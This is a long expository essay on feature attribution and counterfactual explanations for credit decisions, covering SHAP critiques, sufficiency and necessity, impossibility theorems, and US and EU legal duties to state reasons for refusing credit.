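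In the experiments, the best feature sets the new algorithm found had higher sufficiency than SHAP's top features at every set size. This was almost guaranteed, since the algorithm searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. The comparison with the Anchors software is more informative, because Anchors also searches for sufficiency. Anchors missed a sufficiency threshold of 0.9 on 14 of 100 credit applications, while the new algorithm met it on all of them. However, the new algorithm checks every combination of features, which is impractical when there are many.

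### Redundant evidence

A sufficient set of features can leave out others that matter just as much. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti et al., 2024) shows this with a neural network that detects bleeding in brain scans. For scans with several haemorrhages, the small sufficient region covered one or two of them but never all, because one is enough for the network to report bleeding. The necessary region covered at least part of every haemorrhage, since any that remained visible would still support the prediction. Integrated Gradients and other standard methods often found sufficient regions but no small necessary ones.

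Bharti and colleagues define both properties on the score. A set is sufficient to the extent that keeping it alone reproduces the prediction, and necessary to the extent that removing it returns the prediction to the baseline. They then look for a set of limited size that minimises

α · (sufficiency error) + (1 − α) · (necessity error)

where α, unrelated to Mothilal and colleagues' α, sets the balance between the two properties. If this total is ε, the set's sufficiency error is at most ε/α and its necessity error at most ε/(1 − α).

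For the refused applicant with a zero baseline, keeping only late payments gives a score of 1, so the sufficiency error is 4. Removing them gives the baseline score, so the necessity error is 0. For debt, the sufficiency error is 5 and the necessity error is 1. If the explanation may name only one feature, the total error is 4α for late payments and 4α + 1 for debt. Late payments therefore have the lower total at every α, although the two features tie when only the decision is considered.

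The paper also gives a lower bound on the Shapley value of a set, treating the set as one player and all the remaining features as the other. It states the bound for any α, but the bound holds in general only for α = ½. At α = 0.1, the lower bound for late payments is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, which exceeds their true Shapley value of 3. At α = ½, the bound is exactly 3.

### Sufficient sets and changes determine each other

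In the logical version, the two kinds of explanation contain the same information. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is dropped. A set of features is a change if altering some or all of them can reverse the decision, and it is a minimal change if no smaller part of it can. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that each minimal sufficient set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal changes, and that each minimal change is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient sets.

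The argument is short:

1. Take a sufficient set S and a change C. If they had no feature in common, we could make the change while keeping all of S. But keeping S fixes the decision, so S and C must overlap.
2. Now take a set S that overlaps with every change, and suppose it isn't sufficient. Then some input matches the person on S but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs from the person form a change that doesn't overlap with S, which is a contradiction.
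3. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every change, and the smallest of them are the minimal hitting sets. The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged.

For the refused applicant, the minimal changes are late payments alone and debt alone. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from each minimal change, so the only minimal sufficient set is the pair. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern. In Mothilal and colleagues' three-feature model, the minimal changes are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

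It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. Such a feature is called relevant, and any other is irrelevant. A person who had every minimal change could work out every minimal sufficient set, but in practice an applicant gets one or two counterfactuals, which isn't enough.

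### The relevance objection to SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that an irrelevant feature should get an attribution of zero and a relevant one shouldn't. SHAP can fail on both counts. Their example has three yes-or-no features and the formula

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)

Let x₁ mean that the applicant is a customer of the bank, x₂ that they have a good record there, and x₃ that they have a good record elsewhere. The bank approves customers with a good record at the bank and non-customers with a good record elsewhere. SHAP averages over the unknown features, treating all eight combinations of feature values as equally likely.

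| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal changes | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Refuse | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} | (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Approve | {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | (0, 3/8, 1/8) |

The first applicant is a customer with a bad record at the bank, which is sufficient for refusal. The record elsewhere is irrelevant, but SHAP gives it an attribution of 1/8. For the second applicant, being a customer is relevant, but SHAP gives it zero. Revealing this feature raises the expected output when only x₂ is known and lowers it by the same amount when only x₃ is known, so the two effects cancel. The features are independent, so correlation does not explain these results.

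In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist however many features a model has. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can get the largest SHAP value. They think the number of affected models is significant, but their lower bounds don't show that such models are common. For irrelevant features with non-zero values, the bound covers roughly 250 of the 65,536 possible models with four yes-or-no features, and the share it covers shrinks as features are added. The true share could be much higher.

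The same paper defines a necessary feature as one that belongs to every minimal sufficient set. By the duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. The paper adds that the definition could use minimal changes instead of minimal sufficient sets. This is wrong, because each of the lender's two features is necessary but belongs to only one of the two minimal changes.

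### How defenders can reply

A defender of SHAP can question whether x₃ is really irrelevant to the refused customer. Ceasing to be a customer would reverse the decision only because the record elsewhere is good. If that record were bad, x₂ and x₃ together would be a second sufficient reason for refusal, and the applicant would have to change either x₂ or both x₁ and x₃. A good record elsewhere makes the refusal easier to reverse, so SHAP's positive 1/8 has the right sign. "Irrelevant" has a precise meaning here, narrower than "makes no difference to the applicant".

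SHAP's values are also correct as averages, and mislead only people who read them as a list of the reasons for this decision.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, accept part of this defence. They keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function. Their main replacement is

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, so each feature adds either 0 or 1 to the value when it is included. It adds 1 in at least one order exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, so irrelevant features, and only those, get zero. The refused customer's values are (½, ½, 0), and the approved customer's are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The lender's refused applicant gets ½ for late payments and ½ for debt. Because of the duality, a value function based on changes to features gives the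 same numbers.

The replacement loses information that ordinary SHAP provides. Its values always add up to 1, whatever the score, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted in the applicant's favour. They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose exact SHAP values can be computed in reasonable (polynomial) time, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

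When the output is a number, someone must also decide how large a difference counts as a change. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the model predicts 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it predicts −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the prediction, yet the ordinary SHAP values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. The corrected values depend on the tolerance. If any difference counts, they are (1, 0). The paper sets the tolerance at 0.5, so a difference of exactly 0.5 counts as no change. By that definition 1.5 is no different from 1, so x₂ = 1 is sufficient too and the values should be (½, ½), which the paper's table does not reflect. Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, avoids the problem by counting any difference.

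Létoffé and colleagues also tried a fix that takes less computation. It applies SHAP to a yes-or-no output that indicates whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the modified version did so for none. The fix can't help with the bank example, where the output is already yes or no.

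The 2026 overview describes nuSHAP, software that estimates the corrected values for larger models. It can check sufficiency on a sample, where a set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that shares the applicant's values for those features gets the same prediction. If nobody else in the sample shares any of the applicant's exact values, all features get equal credit, as they do with conditional Shapley values computed from exact matches.

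The overview compares the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.84 on the iris flower dataset, which has only four features, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation, but this overstates the disagreement on the smaller datasets. Low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things, but it doesn't show which one an applicant should trust.

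### Conflicts among counterfactuals

Turning to counterfactuals doesn't avoid impossibility theorems. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that a method for producing counterfactuals might have, and prove that seven combinations are impossible:

| Always gives an explanation, and also | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality, coreness | Never empty; names only values that everyone with this decision shares |
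| Feasibility, sceptical validity | Names only the person's own values; any change to all of them reverses the decision |
| Novelty, strong validity | Names only new values; everyone with those values gets a different decision |
| Non-triviality, feasibility, novelty | Never empty; names only the person's own values and only new ones |
| Feasibility, weak validity | Names only the person's own values; putting them into the input reverses the decision |
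| Non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | Never empty; the same for everyone with this decision; names only the person's own values |
| Non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | Never empty; the same for everyone with this decision; names only new values |

The fourth and fifth rows are true almost by definition, because no value is both old and new, and replacing a person's values with the same values changes nothing. The second and third rows describe properties that people might reasonably want together.

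For the second row, Amgoud and Cooper use a model that suggests an outing. It picks the beach in hot weather, the mountains in mild weather with a friend who likes climbing or in freezing weather with a friend who likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would still pick the cinema if only the weather changed to mild, or if only the friend's hobby changed to climbing. Changing both features can also leave the choice the same, as on a mild day with a friend who likes skiing. So there is no set of features for which every change would alter the decision.

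For the third row, take a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on, and no otherwise. When both are on, turning off either one changes the output from no to yes. But having the first switch off doesn't guarantee a yes, because the model also outputs no when both are off.

Every impossible combination of properties includes the requirement that a method always give an explanation. Without that requirement, a method can have all the other properties, but only because a method that never gives an explanation satisfies them trivially.

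Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce the weakest of five types of counterfactual, a change that works if everything else stays the same. For the refused applicant, reducing debt to 1.7 is such a change. If late payments rose to 2 in the meantime, the score would be 7.78 and the lender would still refuse. "No late payments" is a stronger counterfactual because it makes the score zero at any level of debt. The same isn't true of "no debt", since someone with four late payments and no debt scores 4. The two features tie only if each is limited to the applicant's own value or zero.

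The weak type always exists, which explains its popularity. Amgoud and Cooper think the stronger types that name the person's own values suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. The two researchers infer this from earlier psychology research and didn't test it on users.

### Which changes count as possible

All these definitions depend on the set of alternatives. Suppose the lender doesn't let applicants erase past late payments, so the number can only stay at 1 or rise. Then only a lower debt can reverse the refusal. A debt of 2 is also sufficient for refusal by itself, since the score is already 5 with one late payment and more would raise it. Late payments become irrelevant and debt becomes the whole reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

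Researchers face this choice in every application. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests whether the features that language models cite match the ones that affect their answers. When a model recommends a financial adviser, the test masks 17 of the client's 18 features but leaves the list of candidate advisers in place. A feature that is sufficient with that list might not be sufficient with another. Bharti and colleagues similarly name the distribution that replaces missing features as a main limitation of their method.

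If the explanation is meant as advice, the user also needs a causal model, because changing one feature in real life can change others. Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a 23-year-old man whom a credit model rejected. Treating the features as independent, their algorithm suggested a more skilled job or a loan of 30 months instead of 45. When it used a causal diagram they drew for the example, its suggestions included turning 24 and being female. Turning 24 was by far the easiest change, since age affects several other features in the diagram. They set the sufficiency threshold to zero, so a suggestion had to work only some of the time. Neither an applicant nor a lender could do much with the suggestion to be female, but the algorithm will keep producing it until someone removes sex from the candidate factors.

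## What the law requires of a stated reason

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit, all of which the Act calls adverse actions. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the reasons or explain how to get them.

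Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just tell the refused applicant that a score of 5 missed its standard.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the stated reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors in that system, and it must name every principal reason, even one the applicant might find puzzling. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

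The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A US notice therefore doesn't have to provide recourse, although courts have said that one purpose of the notice is to help people improve their credit or correct a mistake. An applicant who has never paid late can spot an error from the words "late payments" alone.

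The requirement to name only scored factors also restricts the choice of attribution method. Conditional Shapley values can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, and a lender couldn't give that feature as a reason.

Some reasons don't come from a model. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from the employee's review.

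### Two accepted comparisons

The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group's average. One uses all applicants as the comparison group, and the other uses only those who scored at or just above the minimum needed to pass. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

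Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. If a model adds up these points, the gap between the applicant and the group on one factor equals that factor's Shapley value under the marginal rule, with the group as the baseline. (The sign is reversed for the lender in our example, where a high score is bad.) The commentary therefore allows two different baselines.

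Even on a scorecard, the main reason for a refusal can depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is late payments and x₂ is debt, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant at (1, 2) scores 7 and is refused. If the average for all applicants is (0.5, 1), this applicant scores 1.5 points above average for late payments and 2 points above for debt, so debt is the main reason. If the lender compares the applicant with those who barely passed, and their average is (0.4, 1.7), the differences are 1.8 and 0.6 points, so late payments are the main reason.

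The lender's original model, x₁ + x₁·x₂², isn't a scorecard, because debt has no points of its own. Shapley values can stand in for the missing points, but they depend on the comparison:

| Comparison | Score compared with | Late payments | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments or debt, (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2 | Late payments |
| All applicants | 1 (average) | 1.75 | 2.25 | Debt |
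| Barely passed, at (0.9, 1.8) | 3.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 | Debt |
| Barely passed, at (0.5, 2.6) | 3.88 | 3.19 | −2.07 | Late payments |

The second row assumes that applicants resemble the customers in the earlier example, with average late payments of 0.5, average squared debt of 1 and no relation between the two.

The third row starts from the person at (0.9, 1.8), who scores 3.816 and narrowly gets the loan. Raising late payments to the applicant's level adds 0.424 to the score if it happens first and 0.5 if it happens after debt has risen, for an average of 0.462. Raising debt adds 0.684 if it happens first and 0.76 if it happens second, for an average of 0.722.

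Late payments receive the larger share of the score difference when the baseline is (0, 0), and debt does when it is (0.9, 1.8). Both comparisons describe the same model correctly. The first explains the 5-point difference between the applicant and someone with a spotless record. The second explains the 1.18-point difference between the applicant and someone who was barely approved, whose values are 10% lower on both features. Debt has the larger share there because the formula squares it, so a small percentage change in debt moves this score more than the same change in late payments.

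The nearer baseline also nearly removes the disagreement between attribution methods. Integrated Gradients gives 0.461 and 0.723 against (0.9, 1.8), which are almost the same as the Shapley values, whereas the two methods gave different main reasons against (0, 0). They nearly agree here because a smooth model is nearly linear over a short distance, and both methods give the same answer for a linear model.

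But people who barely passed can differ greatly from one another. The person in the last row has half as many late payments as the applicant and more debt. Compared with that person, the applicant's debt counts in the applicant's favour, and late payments are the only reason for the refusal. If a lender averages over everyone near the cutoff, the result depends on the mix of people there.

With only two features, the lender could list both in the first three cases, and the order would hardly matter. The order matters much more when the notice has room for only four of hundreds of features.

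### Which rules are in force

The CFPB once had guidance on applying these rules to complicated models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred lenders from using a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the agency warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the proper use of Regulation B's sample forms.

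The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The agency's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), withdrew them along with dozens of other documents. The agency explained that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. Its examples of legally mistaken guidance concern other subjects, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

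The duty didn't change, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Much of the 2022 circular quoted the regulation and its commentary. Lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, or its warning about validation. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC, 2025).

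A later rule did amend Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) made three main changes:

- It ended the regulation's recognition of disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise be refused.

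NCLC gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and reports a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule.

The rule amends sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9, which contains the notice duty. Under one revised comment, lenders must still send the section 1002.9 notice when they reject someone from a special purpose program. The lawsuit therefore shouldn't affect the duty, whichever side wins.

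### How lenders produce reasons

The regulation doesn't mention SHAP, but banks use it. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, describes current practice in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), based on discussions among banks. Some lenders restrict their models enough to read the reasons directly from them, while others build more complex models and explain them afterwards. Lenders used to explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions, but FinRegLab now advises against using such proxy models for these notices.

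The choice of method often follows the type of model. For tree-based models, lenders frequently use a version of SHAP with the marginal rule, and FinRegLab cites Janzing and colleagues in support. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients. Two banks whose models give almost identical scores could therefore state different main reasons, since these two methods rank different features first for our applicant with (0, 0) as the baseline.

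Lenders also choose different comparison groups. SHAP software often defaults to a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Because they are explaining a refusal, many lenders use approved applicants instead, while some use everyone who applied. Others compare each applicant with the best achievable score, which is what (0, 0) represents in the lender's model. These lenders don't have to recalculate the reasons when they move their cutoff.

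A lender that compares an applicant with all approved applicants, or with the best achievable score, is using neither of the commentary's two comparison groups, so it has to rely on the allowance for substantially similar results. Similar results aren't guaranteed. In the table, comparing with (0, 0) gives a different main reason than comparing with all applicants.

The next step is to turn features into reasons that people can understand. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the four largest Shapley values all belong to measures of missed card payments: 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Listing the top four features would fill the notice with versions of the same reason. The lender instead adds their values and reports a single reason, "too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts", with a total of 0.7. That leaves room for credit utilization (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy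 (0.1).

FinRegLab considers this addition valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. Adding them preserves the overall total, but a group's sum can differ from the Shapley value the group would get as a single player. Suppose two late-payment features and debt have a three-way interaction worth 6 points, and debt adds 1.5 on its own. Summing the individual values gives late payments 4 points and debt 3.5. Treating the two late-payment features as one player gives late payments 3 and debt 4.5, so debt becomes the main reason. Owen values, which some lenders have begun using for correlated features, also give totals of 3 and 4.5.

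The wording of a reason can also make it wrong. A model may assign higher risk to both very low and very high credit use, so "credit usage too high" would be false for applicants whose low use raised their predicted risk. Lenders can check for this by plotting how the model's predictions change with each feature. Some then constrain the model so that predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a feature increases, though this can make the model less accurate. The law doesn't require lenders to state a direction, but any direction they state must be correct.

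### How well the reasons hold up

FinRegLab suggests testing each reason by changing the data behind it. The lender takes a refused applicant, replaces all the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, and scores the result. The score should improve, and the reason should rank lower. Changing the data behind lower-ranked reasons should improve the score less.

But this test is itself occlusion, applied to groups of features with a good applicant as the baseline, so it mostly shows whether one attribution method agrees with another. With (0, 0) as the good applicant, our applicant's Shapley ranking passes and the Integrated Gradients ranking fails. The test can still detect a stated reason that has no effect on the score. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test doesn't provide perfect ground truth.

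An earlier study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), ran similar tests on commercial tools. It gave the same credit models to seven technology companies and added open-source tools for comparison. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, all trained on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. A tool did well if changing the features it named reduced the predicted risk of default more than changing random or closely correlated features did. Other applicants with similar values for the named features also had to be likely to be refused.

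The tools that did well on both simple and complex models all used a version of SHAP and picked the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ranking by absolute size is a mistake for this purpose because it ignores the sign. In the last row of the table above, it would make debt the second reason for the refusal, although debt counted in the applicant's favour.

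These results support using SHAP carefully, but the companies couldn't see the names of some features, and the study didn't test how lenders turn features into the reasons that applicants read. Even the best tools rarely identified a few features that would reverse a refusal if only those features changed. Changing broader groups of related features sometimes offered a plausible route to approval.

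### The European duties

European law is less specific about how many reasons to give and how to choose them, but it can require more explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or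 court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Our lender could do this with a counterfactual, such as saying that it would have approved the application at a debt of 1.7. A US notice doesn't need to include a counterfactual.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't specify a method or a baseline.

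Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which makes it less clear when a refused applicant could rely on the new right.

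## What the impossibility results imply for legal reasons

Whether an attribution can serve as a legal reason depends on what the reason is for. FinRegLab finds three aims in the legislative history of American credit notices and the debates since: discouraging discrimination, helping applicants catch errors, and teaching them how their finances affect their access to credit. The impossibility theorems have different implications for telling applicants what counted, showing them what to change, and letting people detect errors or discrimination.

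### Three purposes of a stated reason

The theorems allow a lender to truthfully name the factors that counted in its own model, but ranking those factors can be difficult. If the model is additive and the lender has fixed a single baseline, then each feature gets the same score from occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. When features interact, the ranking can depend on the choice of method, because the methods divide interactions differently. It can also depend on the choice of baseline when the rules allow several. The theorem about retraining matters only if the reason has to hold for models other than the one that made the decision.

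Showing applicants what to change is harder. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies if an applicant must infer the effect of a change from complete and linear attributions, knowing little else about the model. If the explanation itself recommends a change, the result of Fokkema and colleagues applies, and for some models the advice must change abruptly between similar applicants. Neither theorem makes a US notice unlawful, because the notice doesn't have to give advice. FinRegLab mentions past bankruptcies, which stay on a credit report for years. An applicant can't undo a bankruptcy, but the lender must still state it if it was a principal reason.

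People can catch errors in the data regardless of the theorems, because the name of a factor in the notice can be enough to reveal a mistake. Errors in features that the notice leaves out stay hidden.

Detecting discrimination is much harder, because it requires knowing how the model treats other people. SHAP values can be uninformative unless the reader knows a limit on the model's complexity. Günther and colleagues add that a collection of uninformative explanations, however large, is still uninformative. A civil rights group that gathered thousands of notices therefore couldn't rely on the attributions in them, though it could still compare the decisions themselves.

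### Can any attribution satisfy the law?

The conclusion that no attribution can satisfy the law follows from the theorems only if the law requires one correct ranking, the model is too complex for readers to know its general shape, and people will use the notice to predict what the model does with other inputs.

US lenders' duty to give reasons is better understood as a duty to name accurate principal factors, and more than one method can do that. For our refused applicant, a notice that lists both late payments and debt is correct under the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Some of the legal language does suggest a single right answer. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the requirement that a lender disclose the "actual reasons for denial" and leave out no principal reason. But the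 official commentary also accepts two comparison groups, which can produce different rankings, and no statute or regulation defines "principal" mathematically. Barocas and colleagues point out that lawmakers often leave such terms open for later interpretation.

This tolerance helps less when a model has hundreds of features. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit reports and scores, also requires lenders to disclose "key factors", and Barocas and colleagues describe four as a hard limit under that requirement. The choice of attribution method then determines which factors the lender leaves out.

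The other two premises don't always hold either. Some lenders use scorecards or other restricted models, and a US notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. The argument is stronger in Europe, where the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would apply to a company that tried to show this with only a list of SHAP values from a complex model. The company could avoid the problem by running the model on the changed data.

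### Does any recognised method comply?

Using a recognised method does not by itself make a lender compliant, because recognised methods can produce reasons that are plainly wrong. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model never uses, and ranking SHAP values by absolute size can present a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

A correct Shapley calculation doesn't determine which baseline a lender should use or how it should word its reasons. Shapley values add up exactly whichever baseline the lender picks. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that an exact total shows only that the attributions account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate. The total also doesn't determine the wording, because a large Shapley value for a group of credit card features could reflect high utilization,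 a high balance or a low credit limit. An applicant would check a different record for errors in each case.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

This freedom matters more because lenders and applicants want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refusal. A lender that expects a challenge has an incentive to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest. It can do this without lying, by choosing the attribution method and its settings, the reference data and even the model.

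Suppose a lender adds 3 points for each late payment and 2 points for living in a certain postcode, and refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant from that postcode with one late payment scores 5, but would score 3 if they lived anywhere else. Applicants average 0.7 late payments, and a fifth of them live in the postcode. Compared with all applicants, this applicant gets Shapley values of 3·(1 − 0.7) = 0.9 for late payments and 2·(1 − 0.2) = 1.6 for the postcode, so the postcode is the main reason.

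Now suppose the lender compares the applicant only with others from the same postcode, who also average 0.7 late payments. Late payments still get 0.9, but the postcode gets 0 and drops out of the notice. Both calculations are correct. In a simulation with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues also found that changing the reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

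The US commentary limits this tactic, since a comparison within one postcode doesn't give results similar to either official comparison. The European provisions leave more room for it because they don't name a comparison group.

The choice of model gives the lender further freedom. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even for those predictions. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

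These experiments show that a lender could pick a convenient explanation, but not that lenders do. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for a regulator, but most applicants can't query the model. A stated reason also puts the lender on record, so if an examiner later changes the cited feature and the score doesn't change, the notice becomes evidence against the lender.

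### Assumptions that remain with a simple model

Some problems would remain even if everyone acted in good faith and the model were simple. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind principal reasons and counterfactual explanations, none of which depends on the impossibility theorems.

The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for five years scores 55. "You needed $5,000 more income" is a correct counterfactual. But if the applicant takes a new job at $50,000, the years in the job fall to zero and the score drops to 50. Staying for two more years with a $1,000 raise would have brought the score to 60.

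The idea that the data can show which changes are comparable is also an assumption. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for that person. This objection is weaker for principal reasons taken from a scorecard, because its points already put the features on one scale.

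Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Advice to stay in a job to get a loan could lead someone to turn down a better job with health insurance.

Explanations often assume that the model is stable, that moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps, and that the outcome is either yes or no. But lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would earn an applicant a low-interest loan may differ from those that would earn a high-interest one. A lender could choose to describe the changes that lead to its most profitable loan.

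Barocas and colleagues also show that advice can make discrimination harder to detect. A counterfactual usually names whatever is easiest to change. If a refusal depended largely on a characteristic such as race, the counterfactual could hide this and lead the applicant to believe they controlled the outcome. A list of principal reasons should include that characteristic even though nobody can act on it, so the two kinds of explanation are not interchangeable.

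### Article 86 and uninformative explanations

With Article 86 of the AI Act in mind, Günther and colleagues call current local explanations unsuitable for regulation. They argue that without assurances that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, people can't deduce anything tangible about the model, which surely isn't what legislators intended.

The theorems don't establish this legal conclusion, because the article requires only an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could truthfully say that the score determined the refusal and that debt contributed most to the gap between the applicant and approved customers. That statement may describe the main elements correctly even if it doesn't show how the model treats other inputs.

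The argument is stronger if Article 86 is meant to let people contest decisions. Günther and colleagues say that there should ideally be some way to verify or contest an explanation, and a bare list of attributions gives the recipient almost nothing to check. They also note that the interpretation of such laws is still debated. Their view is a good reason to ask for more than attributions, but it doesn't prove that attributions breach the article.

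### Reasons that depend on the training seed

Caraker and colleagues argue that a notice can change with the random seed used in training. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) and three unrelated features, and trained 25 boosted-tree models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8% of refused applicants.

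Real notices would probably change less often. A lender that groups related features might report all five as "income", so a swap between salary and bonus wouldn't alter the notice. With 25 models, a single model with a different result may also be enough to count a reason as unstable.

The same paper also reports results for a synthetic credit dataset where income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99. Their order flipped only 8% of the time, although the paper's introduction describes the choice between them as a coin flip.

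Another objection to the legal argument is that only one model scored the applicant, and Regulation B requires the lender to give the factors that model used. For the same reason, Caraker and colleagues' remedy could make a notice inaccurate. They would average over 25 models and report income and debt-to-income ratio as joint main reasons, which may be false of the model that made the decision. They report that averaging made every top reason stable, but this means little if all 25 models went into one average, because there would be no other average to compare it with.

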